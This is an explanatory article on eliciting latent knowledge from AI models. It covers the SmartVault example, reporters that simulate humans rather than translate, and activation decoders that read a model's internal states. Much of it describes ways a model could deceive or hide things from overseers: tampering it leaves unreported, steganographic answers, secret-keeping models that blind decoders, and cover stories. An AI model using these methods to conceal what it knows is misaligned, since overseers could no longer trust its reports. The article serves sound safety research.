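# Self-verbalization and separate decoders as reporters for eliciting latent knowledge

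## The reporter problem and the kinds of decoder

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what a machine-learning model knows when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, set out the problem in a December 2021 report. Its proposals centre on a reporter, a system that uses the internal state of the subject model, the model under study, to answer questions about what that model knows. The ELK literature calls the subject model the predictor.

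A reporter can be built from the subject's own weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network computes, or from a different model, which then has to learn to read the subject from outside. A reporter that reuses the subject's weights starts with the subject's concepts, which might make honest translation easier to learn. Reusing the weights might also give a deceptive subject some influence over the report.

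### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system runs them. The core of the system is the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People rate these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video rates best.

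However, the ratings are based on the video, not on the room itself. Some action sequences end with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and these are rated as highly as sequences that really protect the diamond. A predictor that gets the footage right in such a case must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not have worked out what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. The latent knowledge is this information about the tampering. More cameras would help against some plans, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them at once, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" objects to the prospect of having to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own security system.

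They would rather ask the predictor. They deliberately ask plain questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened. If the answer is "no", the evaluator can reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to "know" the answer to a question, but they list signs that it does. The question is about a definite fact in the world, some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with that fact, and the correlation is part of why the model performs well. The model's output on the given input also does better than it would have if the fact had been otherwise. Their goal is therefore modest: the model should not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer.

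### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough for humans to spot. Humans answer questions about each episode, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Developers hope it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault and humans can no longer follow what happens.

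Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator states in human terms what the subject's internal state represents. A human simulator states what a human would conclude from the visible evidence, whether or not the conclusion is true. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would believe.

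Take the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Can humans tell? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond; the screen later rips | The diamond, then a torn picture | Yes | No | No | No |
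| A robber takes over the camera feed flawlessly and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| A robber leaves a fake that looks perfect on camera | The diamond | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable training answers, and the two reporters agree on those rows. They therefore have the same loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, so the data doesn't favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. If a case like the last two rows enters the training set labelled with the human's mistaken "yes", training favours the human simulator, because its answer matches the label while the direct translator's truthful answer increases its loss.

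An appendix writes both reporters out exactly, in a toy world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Humans in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. Let p(c) be the probability that it gives to a cell history c, let obs(c) be what humans would observe in that history, and let q(o | obs(c)) be the probability that a human who saw those observations would give to an object history o. Asked how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters compute:

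- direct translator: Σ p(c), summed over the cell histories c that contain the object's cell pattern there and then;
- human simulator: Σ p(c) · q(o | obs(c)), summed over all cell histories c and over the object histories o that contain the object there and then.

The direct translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, but the human simulator doesn't, because it uses the predictor only to find out what humans will see.

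Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers, and then labels the episode. The operator might have thought of a hundred software vulnerabilities and exploited the ninth, which the observers never considered. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. It would not penalize one that does the best possible inference with human concepts, because that reporter checks for all hundred, yet it still fails on an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants improve the humans' understanding before anyone writes a label, and they find the same problem. The reporter can simulate the better-informed human, and it fails wherever the predictor knows more than the assistants could teach with the available compute.

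The argument shows that good answers on checkable questions are weak evidence of honesty on the rest. It does not predict that training will produce a human simulator. The authors look for any plausible case in which a method fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, would find. Something other than the training answers has to determine which reporter training produces, and the reporter's input is one candidate.

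### How the reporter connects to the predictor

The 2021 report describes this in more than one way. The main text splits the predictor's work into two steps, inferring what is going on and then turning the result into a video. The reporter is a second "head", an extra output branch, that shares all of the "figure out what's going on" computation with the predictor.

The appendix on generative modelling describes a slightly different setup more explicitly. The predictor takes the earlier footage and the actions and produces a probability distribution over z, a vector of numbers that describes the situation. Another function turns z into the later footage. Both use the same set of parameters, θ. The reporter is a separate function of the question and z, with its own parameters, θ_reporter. In each training step, the procedure samples z from the predictor's best estimate of what happened in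 an episode, given its outcome. A human then poses a question that they think has a clear answer, and the reporter incurs a loss if its answer is bad.

The formal problem statement leaves the reporter's design open. It requires only a modified model that can answer a question after producing its usual outputs, with little extra overhead. A comment reply on ARC's post offering prizes for ELK proposals similarly allows the reporter to be another head on the model or the result of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

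These designs all read the predictor's internal state, but they differ in how much else they inherit from it. A small head with fresh parameters takes the predictor's conclusions as input and must learn from scratch how to put them into words. A fine-tuned copy of the whole predictor starts with everything the predictor has learned. Fine-tuning a video predictor has a drawback, because the model may not produce language at all. Fine-tuning the whole model is more practical with a large language model, which already produces language, and most recent experiments do this.

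### Activations, and how to put one into a prompt

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the layers after it update these vectors in turn. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position as the model processes a text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write it as h(ℓ,t)(x), for layer ℓ, position t and input text x. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main subject of their experiments, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Because every position can draw on the positions before it, the activation at a late token may carry information about all the preceding text and about what the model will do next.

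Most activation decoders rely on the fact that a model's later layers operate on vectors, which don't have to come from words. The experimenter runs the subject on some text and saves an activation. They then write a second prompt for the decoder, containing a question and a meaningless placeholder token, and replace the placeholder's vector with the saved activation. The decoder runs as usual from there and answers as if the placeholder were a word with whatever meaning the activation carries.

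The details vary. Li and colleagues insert the vector at the embedding layer. So do Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, who read from layer 15 of the subject, on the reasoning that middle layers hold the richest meaning and that an early insertion point leaves the decoder the most layers in which to process it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the vector after the second layer, and they add it to the placeholder's own vector instead of overwriting it:

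h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector, v is the saved activation, and the double bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer have a comparable size. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition over direct replacement because replacement made activations grow excessively during training. Their prompts give the layer number, then one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then the question.

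*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example similar to the vault. A reporter would be useful here because the subject model's visible output may never mention whether it believes it is under evaluation or in deployment. The paper took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject and asked a decoder which of the two the subject believed. It asked the question with the options in both orders, to cancel any preference for the option named last, and compared the decoder's scores for each word.

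Insertion has a weakness, which is that a vector from the middle of a network does not look like the vectors that the early layers normally receive. Pan and colleagues blame this mismatch for the brittleness of decoders that get no training. Scale alone matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues tested one such method, they tried each vector at five lengths, from its original length to fifty times that, and kept the best description. The obstacle is larger when the subject and decoder are different models. Their vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, there is no general reason for a given direction to mean the same thing in both models. Where the numbers differ, Li and colleagues train a separate linear projection for each layer of the subject, a matrix that converts the layer's vectors to the number of dimensions the decoder uses.

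### Five arrangements

The simplest reporter is the subject itself, answering in ordinary conversation. This native self-report needs no access to activations. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained models to have specific odd behaviours, then asked them, for example, whether they had unusual characteristics that appeared only for certain prompts. Across three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the unmodified models described the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time.

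Adapted self-report adds a small trained change to the subject's weights, usually through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions that can be switched on or off. Shenoy and colleagues train one such addition, the introspection adapter, across many models with known behaviours. With the adapter on, the subject answers questions about itself, still with no activation in the prompt.

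A self-decoder does receive an activation. It is the subject model itself, with unchanged weights, run a second time on a prompt that contains the activation vector. SelfIE, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, works this way, and Li and colleagues tried it at five sizes. A later variant, in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), trains a small function to transform the vector before it is inserted, and leaves the language model unchanged. The simplest version of this function has one more parameter than the vector has entries and achieves most of the improvement.

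A copied decoder starts as a copy of the subject and is then trained to describe activations. Pan and colleagues always start from a copy, and the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are copies with a LoRA added. An external decoder starts from a different model. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a trained adapter converts the subject's activation into a series of word-like vectors that a decoder from another model family can take as input.

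| Arrangement | Starts from whose weights? | Does training change them? | Receives an activation? | Does the acting subject produce the words? | Published system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native self-report | The subject's | No | No | Yes | Unmodified baseline models in Shenoy and colleagues |
| Adapted self-report | The subject's | A small addition, with the rest frozen | No | Yes, with the addition switched on | Introspection adapters |
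| Self-decoder | The subject's | No | Yes | No: the same weights do, in a separate run | SelfIE |
| Copied decoder | A copy of the subject's | Yes, in full or through LoRA | Yes | No | LatentQA decoder of Pan and colleagues |
| External decoder | A different model's | Usually, along with an adapter for the vectors | Yes | No | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |

The fifth column matters most for deception. In the first two arrangements, the network that acts also determines the content of the report. In the other three, the subject supplies only the activation, and a separate run produces the report. For a self-decoder, however, that run uses the same weights as the subject, so any disposition to conceal in those weights is still present.

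### How much of the decoder is "self"

The literature does not make these distinctions consistently. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses "self-explanation" for any method that decodes a model's own activations, including LatentQA and activation oracles, even though both train the decoder. It also uses "self-decoding" for a matched pair of subject and decoder even when the decoder has had LoRA training, which makes it a copied decoder. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their setup is self-explanation only in a looser sense, since they hold the subject fixed and fine-tune only the explainer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* more plainly calls an oracle a trained copy of the base model.

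Decoders are probably better ordered by their distance from the subject model than divided into two groups. The unchanged model is at distance zero. Karvonen and colleagues describe Patchscopes, another method of inserting activations into an unchanged model, as an untrained activation oracle, which puts self-decoders and copied decoders on a single scale according to how much training the copy has had. Adding a LoRA moves the decoder some distance from the subject, and fine-tuning every weight can move it further. Related models come next on the scale. To explain Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues train that model, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned sibling, the 70-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-8B, the only one clearly unrelated to the subject.

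The subject model can also change after the decoder is trained. Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on the activations of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, then apply it without further training to fine-tuned versions of that model, including versions trained to keep a secret. The oracle is itself a copy of the original model, so it shares most of what the subject learned, but its weights never went through the training that taught the subject to hide something. An introspection adapter instead runs on top of the fine-tuned weights, so the effects of that training are active while the model writes its answer.

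## Whether shared concepts make honest translation cheaper

A direct translator and a human simulator can fit the training answers equally well. If training favours solutions that take less information to specify or less computation to run, it will tend to produce whichever of the two needs less. The argument for building a reporter from the subject's own weights is that honest translation then needs little information or computation, but the same may be true of human simulation.

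Christiano and colleagues study explicit versions of this preference. They add a regularizer to the training objective, which is a penalty on some property of the reporter other than its answers. Training then minimizes

loss on the answers + λ · penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. For this part of the analysis they assume that the human labels contain no mistakes, so the reporter with the lower penalty wins. They look for a penalty that favours the direct translator however the predictor happens to work. For every candidate they describe a counterexample, though they regard some of the counterexamples as much weaker than others.

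### Penalizing description length

The simplest penalty is on the reporter's complexity, which is roughly the amount of information needed to specify it. Developers could approximate this penalty with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, or with early stopping, which ends training before the network can fit anything complicated.

Shared concepts seem to favor the direct translator. A human simulator has to model how people think about the vault, including all their concepts, how those concepts relate and how people draw conclusions from them. A translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each concept. Developers could try to increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator for that question needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human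 model to predict what a person would say.

The simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length also depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid objects, the translation may be short. If it represents molecules, the definition of a person gets longer, and it gets longer again for atoms and for physical fields. The human model stays the same size, so translation eventually becomes more complex than simulation. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the growth couldn't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. However, they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep-learning models.

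In their Game of Life world, the translator's dictionary must list every cell in the pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs the rules by which humans expect objects to move and decay, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the dictionary is longer than the humans' entire theory of their world.

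### Penalizing computation

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so a translator can look up the result. A human simulator has to start from the predicted video and work out what a human would conclude, even for one simple question. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the translator's advantage might grow with the size of the AI, since a larger AI would have done more inference that the translator could reuse.

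Looking things up still takes computation, though. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10^13 nodes, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. The inference problems in the training set might also be easy enough for the simulator to solve with a modest, fixed amount of computation. Adding very hard problems doesn't necessarily help, because both reporters may fail on them. For example, if the video shows an encrypted message, the predictor probably can't decrypt it either, so the translator has no decrypted text to look up.

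Developers would need a dataset of questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they say this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones.

They also consider penalizing the reporter for how far into the predictor's computation it reads. A predictor that works through events in order will represent the theft of the diamond before it represents what the camera shows an hour later. The translator can stop reading at the theft, but the simulator has to continue in case a fake screen rips and reveals the theft to the camera.

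But sometimes it is possible to predict what people will believe before predicting what will happen. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so well that no one could notice, and will take the diamond only if the theft is undetectable. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, there is enough information to infer that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can then save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. This shortcut gives correct answers throughout the training set but the wrong answer in this case.

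### Penalizing a loose connection to the predictor

Several other proposals try to detect whether the reporter uses the predictor's representations. One relies on a translator being specific to a single predictor. If developers replace the predictor with another that outputs the same videos but represents the world differently, the translator will produce gibberish, while a human simulator will work as before. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues respond that a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking whether it has the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it doesn't. The check adds little to the reporter's length if the predictor has a short description. A predictor based on low-level physics might have one, because its many atoms all obey the same few laws.

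The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 entries in its early 2022 contest for ELK proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe a group of entries that reward the reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's state. The idea is that when two different situations produce identical video, only the direct translator's answers will differ.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a human would consider possible given the video, then uses the numbers in the state to pick one. Its answers change whenever the state changes, but the changes are unrelated to what happened to the diamond. Wherever simulation takes much less computation than translation, this version also takes less. Similarly, if an experimenter changes an activation and a real decoder's report changes, the decoder is using the activation but may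 not be reading what it means.

Other entrants proposed looking inside the reporter for a model of human reasoning, for instance by training a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could contain the human model in scrambled form, so no second network could easily reuse it. Scrambling adds some overhead, but if simulation needs few enough resources to begin with, training still favours the scrambled simulator over the translator.

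A more demanding test compares the reporter's answers across many episodes. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeated access to one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera. Given X, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the robber, so it expects the diamond to look safe on camera about half the time. A human sees no significance in X and assigns a 1% chance to tampering and 1% to a real defence.

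The diamond looks safe in half of these episodes, and a human would find tampering and a real defence equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both together. If the two events were independent, these rates would make them occur together in about 6% of episodes. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a real defence 1% of the time, with the overlap that independence predicts. An overseer could notice the odd negative correlation between the simulator's two reports without knowing the truth about any single episode.

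To avoid detection, a simulator would have to find such correlations and correct for them. It would need to know in which direction humans are wrong about X, and running the whole predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the simulator could instead use a model of intermediate size, somewhat better than the human's model and far smaller than the predictor. They call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think some check might give direct translation a large computational advantage.

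Most of these counterexamples need a predictor for which human simulation is much simpler or faster than direct translation. Such a predictor would defeat the penalties, which is enough reason to reject them for researchers who want a method that works in the worst case. But the counterexamples don't show that human simulation has this advantage in real models, and reusing the subject's weights is meant to ensure that it doesn't.

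### What a reporter can reuse

A new network that receives the subject's activations has to learn how the subject represents a diamond, a theft or a hacked camera. This part of translation becomes very long in the counterexamples.

The subject's later layers already use these representations to produce outputs, so a reporter that starts with those layers would not need to learn the concepts again. It would only need to learn which words go with them, and if the subject is a language model, the subject has already learned much of that too. On this argument, reusing the layers reduces the same difficulty in translation that the counterexamples rely on.

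However, the same weights may also contain a good model of people. Christiano made this point before the ELK report, in a 2021 post called *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagines training one AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If the task already requires the AI to predict humans, it can use the same machinery to predict which answers will score well. To answer honestly, it might have to build new machinery that turns its thoughts into language. A subject trained on human writing seems especially prone to this problem, since its training consists of predicting what a person would write next.

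Christiano and colleagues accept that some reuse of this kind is likely, and say it "seems almost inevitable" if developers train the predictor and reporter jointly. But they don't treat it as the central problem, because a reporter that couldn't use the predictor's model of humans could still learn its own, and that might still be simpler than translating. They also doubt that the predictor's model of humans could be used to give the translator an advantage. They expect it to help both reporters about equally, since both describe how humans answer questions.

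Another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, sets out the version without reuse. The AI and the human each have a world model, and a correspondence, c, maps states of the AI's model to states of the human's. To answer a question q about a video, the two reporters compute:

- direct translator: Answer(q, c(what the AI believes after seeing the video));
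- human simulator: Answer(q, what the human would believe after seeing the video).

The translator and the simulator both use the same function, Answer, which turns beliefs in human terms into words. The translator also needs c, which might be very complicated. The simulator instead needs the human's prior beliefs and understanding of how events produce observations.

Christiano says he is not very confident that the simulator is simpler. The AI's world model and the correspondence together imply most of the human's world model, so a description that includes the correspondence might be shorter elsewhere. He had already tried to exploit a similar saving with a training procedure that first learns the translation, leaving out the model of humans, and then fills in a human model whose answers agree with the translation on a small set of trusted examples. Since the translation narrows down what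 the humans can be like, it should make up for some of the description length it adds. He concludes that the procedure probably fails when the simulator includes its own model of the human. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a researcher who worked on the idea with him, identifies many further problems and patches some of them.

### The costs in one formula

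The argument for reuse and the reply are about different terms in the same comparison. Translation is the cheaper option when

D + L < O + H

where the letters stand for what training has to add to the weights that the reporter starts with:

- D is the cost of reading the subject's concepts from its activations;
- L is the cost of linking those concepts to words;
- O is the cost of recovering what the human sees;
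- H is the cost of modelling what the human would infer from it.

In Christiano's notation, D and L together account for the correspondence c, while O and H account for the human's side. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and no one has measured these quantities in a real model.

| Illustrative case | D | L | Translation | O | H | Simulation | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
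| New reporter, no reuse | 60 | 20 | 80 | 15 | 40 | 55 | Human simulator |
| Reuse supplies the subject's concepts | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 55 | Direct translator |
| Reuse supplies the concepts and a model of people | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 20 | Human simulator |
| External decoder pretrained on human text | 60 | 20 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 20 | Human simulator |

The second row shows what advocates of reuse hope for, and the third shows what the reply predicts. The fourth row matters for the choice between decoders, because a language model from another family has also read a great deal of human writing, so its H is low too. The reply is therefore a reason to distrust any reporter built from a language model, and it doesn't favour an external decoder over a copied one. The external decoder does worse in these numbers because it can model people easily but still has to learn the subject's concepts.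 Its knowledge of language might reduce L, but even with L at zero, translation would require 60 against 20.

When D and H are both small, the result depends mainly on L and O, which are both hard to estimate. In the vault, O should be low because the predictor is built to output the video that the human sees. When the subject is a language model, the human sees the text, and a reporter with access only to an activation has to recover the text from it. Answering from the recovered text is text inversion, which is easy only if the activation preserves enough of the text. Starting from the subject's weights might make this easier too, since the layers that read the subject's conclusions from an activation can also read traces of its input.

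L may include some of H. A commenter on Christiano's post about the naive strategy pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers, worded differently. To choose the wording that the human labeller would choose, even an honest reporter needs a fairly good model of how the labeller thinks. One remedy, which the ELK report also recommends, is to penalize an answer only if it is clearly worse than some alternative. The honest reporter then doesn't have to match anyone's phrasing, so it has less need to model the labeller.

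The comparison also leaves out the path training takes. One group of contest entries proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and penalizing only the difference between each reporter and the next. Translation might be the easiest way to answer for a very simple predictor. After that, updating the translator slightly might always incur a smaller penalty than switching to simulation. The Alignment Research Center connects this proposal to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so requires only small updates.

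Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually acquires a second way of representing the world, such as one that first models the Game of Life cell by cell and then also begins to model whole objects. The new representation can have almost no influence on the predictions at first, but the translator needs a complete new mapping for it from the start. Adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning the mapping. The likely result is a mixed reporter, which translates what the predictor represents in the old way and simulates humans for the rest. Such a reporter could pass an honesty test on one kind of knowledge and fail on another.

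### Making the predictor depend on the reporter

Developers could arrange for the simulator's answers to cause bad predictions, instead of penalizing the simulator for its length or speed. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a design that does this with a bottleneck. The reporter has access to the world model, but the predictor can get information about what is happening only from the reporter's answers to its queries, which it uses to predict the rest of the video.

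A human simulator's answers leave out whatever a human would have missed. If those facts affect what the camera shows later, omitting them raises the prediction loss. A direct translator passes on everything in the world model that human concepts can express, so the prediction loss favors it. The method works only if some training episodes require superhuman understanding to predict well. The whole system learns from its errors in predicting the video. The part that asks the questions learns by reinforcement because its questions are actions. The reporter also trains on human-labelled answers to keep the exchange in ordinary language.

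Krakovna, Varma and Kumar acknowledge two weaknesses. The first is that the bottleneck may let through more information than it should. The predictor could query a simulator for a description of the raw input and reason from that, or the reporter could hide information in its answers (steganography). They propose penalizing long or high-entropy answers, as well as questions and answers that don't look human. The second weakness is that forcing everything through language may make the system predict less well than an unrestricted one, especially if the answers have to be short.

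The penalties deal with simple steganography, such as a code based on word choice. A code based on facts the human can't check is harder to prevent. The reporter could describe a world that is consistent with the video and choose its unobserved details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to encode whatever the predictor needs. Developers could exclude obviously irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, many relevant facts are also unobserved, including whether tampering has occurred. The reporter might then answer that question in whichever way carries the most information. In the comments on the proposal, its defender agrees that simple measures like an entropy penalty don't solve the general problem. The Alignment Research Center still awarded prizes to proposals of this type, because the counterexample requires the extra pessimistic assumption that the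 reporter can do this encoding efficiently.

A related proposal lets the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons in human concepts. An honest description of the situation would let the second AI do useful work, but a false one might be even more useful. For example, the predictor could describe a room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor wants done, and make the computer's output important to what happens next. The second AI would then work through the calculation, even though the predictor's description had almost nothing to do with the real room. All of these failures can happen without the subject intending to deceive anyone.

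### What the argument predicts

If reuse lowers D, a decoder that starts from the subject's weights should need fewer training examples than an equally capable decoder from another family. Related models should fall in between, depending on how much of the subject's representation they share. Researchers can test this prediction by training the different decoders on the same examples and measuring their accuracy as the number of examples grows.

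But such a gain would not show that the decoder had learned to translate. Reuse may also lower O and H. A decoder that recovers the input text and predicts a human's answer would then learn quickly too, and its training curve could look just like an honest decoder's.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any rate of labelling mistakes well below one in 10,000, and that people can check a small dataset more carefully than a large one. However, they don't want developers to reduce the number of examples needed by sharing parameters between the reporter and the predictor, because sharing might favour imitation of humans. They expect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data, since the hardest cases are those in which it is complex relative to the predictor.

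This warning depends on the same uncertain estimates as the rest of the argument, and it would be wrong for a model with a low D and a high O. An experimenter can find out which reporter a decoder has learned only by asking about cases where the subject's internal state and the visible text support different answers, and where the right answer is known from another source.

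## How a deceptive model could shape reports made with its own weights

A human simulator gives wrong answers without intent to deceive, whatever goals the subject model has. A subject model that knows the truth and has a reason to hide it could also use its influence over the report to conceal it.

### Simulation and deception

The two failures can produce the same answer. Suppose a plan for the vault ends with a perfect fake on the pedestal, and someone asks whether the diamond is safe. A human simulator answers "yes" because a person watching the video would think so. A deceptive subject answers "yes" because a truthful "no" would make the evaluator reject the plan. Their answers can differ if a robber carries the diamond out in plain view. The human simulator answers "no" because anyone who watched the video would see an empty pedestal, but the deceptive subject may still answer "yes"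 if it expects no one to check the footage.

Christiano and colleagues similarly distinguish ontology identification from learned optimization. In ontology identification, the predictor only infers what is happening, and the difficulty is matching its concepts to human ones. In learned optimization, training produces a predictor that reasons towards goals or does some further learning. Most of their report is about ontology identification, though Christiano came to it through the more ominous case, in which training produces a competent agent with its own aims. They see the two as kinds of counterexample with no sharp boundary between them, and they are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other. In 2021 they didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

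Human simulation and deception need different remedies. Developers can work against a human simulator by changing the reporter's training, and they can test for one with cases where the visible evidence misleads. A simple human simulator shouldn't behave differently during a test, but a deceptive subject might, so its honest answers on test questions are much weaker evidence that its other reports are honest. The remedy for deception is to reduce the subject's control over the report. Switching the reporter to another model's weights may do that, but it doesn't prevent simulation. Even a decoder that translates perfectly can give a misleading report if the subject controls what its activations contain.

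Christiano and colleagues point out that a deceptively aligned agent, which behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed, presents the same formal problem as a human simulator. In both cases, developers need a way to favour an honest policy over another with the same training loss.

A model can conceal information without planning to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists strategic misreporting separately from confabulation, but adds that models may learn to give safe-sounding explanations without any explicit deception. For example, a model fine-tuned never to say a certain word conceals it through something closer to habit. Such a habit can affect a report through most of the same mechanisms as a deliberate lie.

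### Routes of influence

A deceptive subject can shape a report most directly by choosing its words. In native self-report, it can draw on the whole conversation, so it may be able to work out what the questioner suspects and which answer would work against it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on asking a model afterwards whether it thought a conversation was a test. The paper's other reason, which applies to honest models too, is that a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it hadn't combined while it was acting, so its answer may describe a belief it formed only when asked.

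A deceptive model could also shape self-reports made with an adapter. The adapter pushes the subject towards disclosure, but the rest of the network is unchanged and still processes the question. An honest model with no hidden objectives and a model that successfully conceals them would both deny having any. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-report alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

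A decoder that runs separately can still inherit a tendency to conceal. A self-decoder keeps this tendency, and a copied decoder loses it only if further training counteracts it. Suppose fine-tuning has taught the subject never to mention a certain project, and developers then train a copy to describe activations from ordinary text. If none of that text involves the project, avoiding the topic never increases the loss, so training doesn't directly discourage the habit. The decoder could describe thousands of activations accurately and still omit the project when an activation represents it.

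Whether the habit of refusing carries over to the decoder depends largely on what triggers it. If the trigger is a user's direct question, the refusal may never occur in the decoder, because its prompt looks quite different. Refusals triggered by the topic are more likely to carry over, because the activation supplies the topic.

A decoder can also develop a blind spot during training that it didn't inherit from its starting weights. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on activations from these models and from the original Qwen3-8B. Every oracle started from the original weights, which had no secrecy training. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the secret word 94% of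 the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse outright.

A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's activations, so the oracle failed at the step that turns those activations into an answer. One plausible explanation is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training while the correct answers were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An external decoder that is not a copy of the subject might also learn to ignore the secret if it were trained on a concealing subject's activations, though Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one model family.

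Subject and copy may also share gaps in what they can put into words, even if neither intends to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the speculative concern that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning that a model uses it but cannot express it in language. In their example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be unable to name the trigger even when researchers can find it by analysing the model's internals. In the cost formula from the last section, L, the cost of linking concepts to words, is high for such information, and reusing the subject's weights does not lower it.

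Further training could fill these gaps, but whoever writes the labelled examples must already know the missing information. An external decoder would presumably have different gaps, although it might lack an equivalent concept altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the problem doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far. This is only limited reassurance, because auditors can notice such an omission only if they know from another source what the decoder should have reported.

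All of these routes affect the step from activation to words. The subject might also change what its activations contain, which would affect every decoder, whatever weights it uses. Some evidence suggests that language models can partly control their own activations. This control probably has limits, because a model that acts on a piece of information has to represent it somewhere, as the vault's predictor does with the tampering. However, a decoder reads only a few activations at a time, so its failure to report the information is evidence only about those activations. A model that tells a cover story also has to represent the story, and a decoder might report that instead of the truth.

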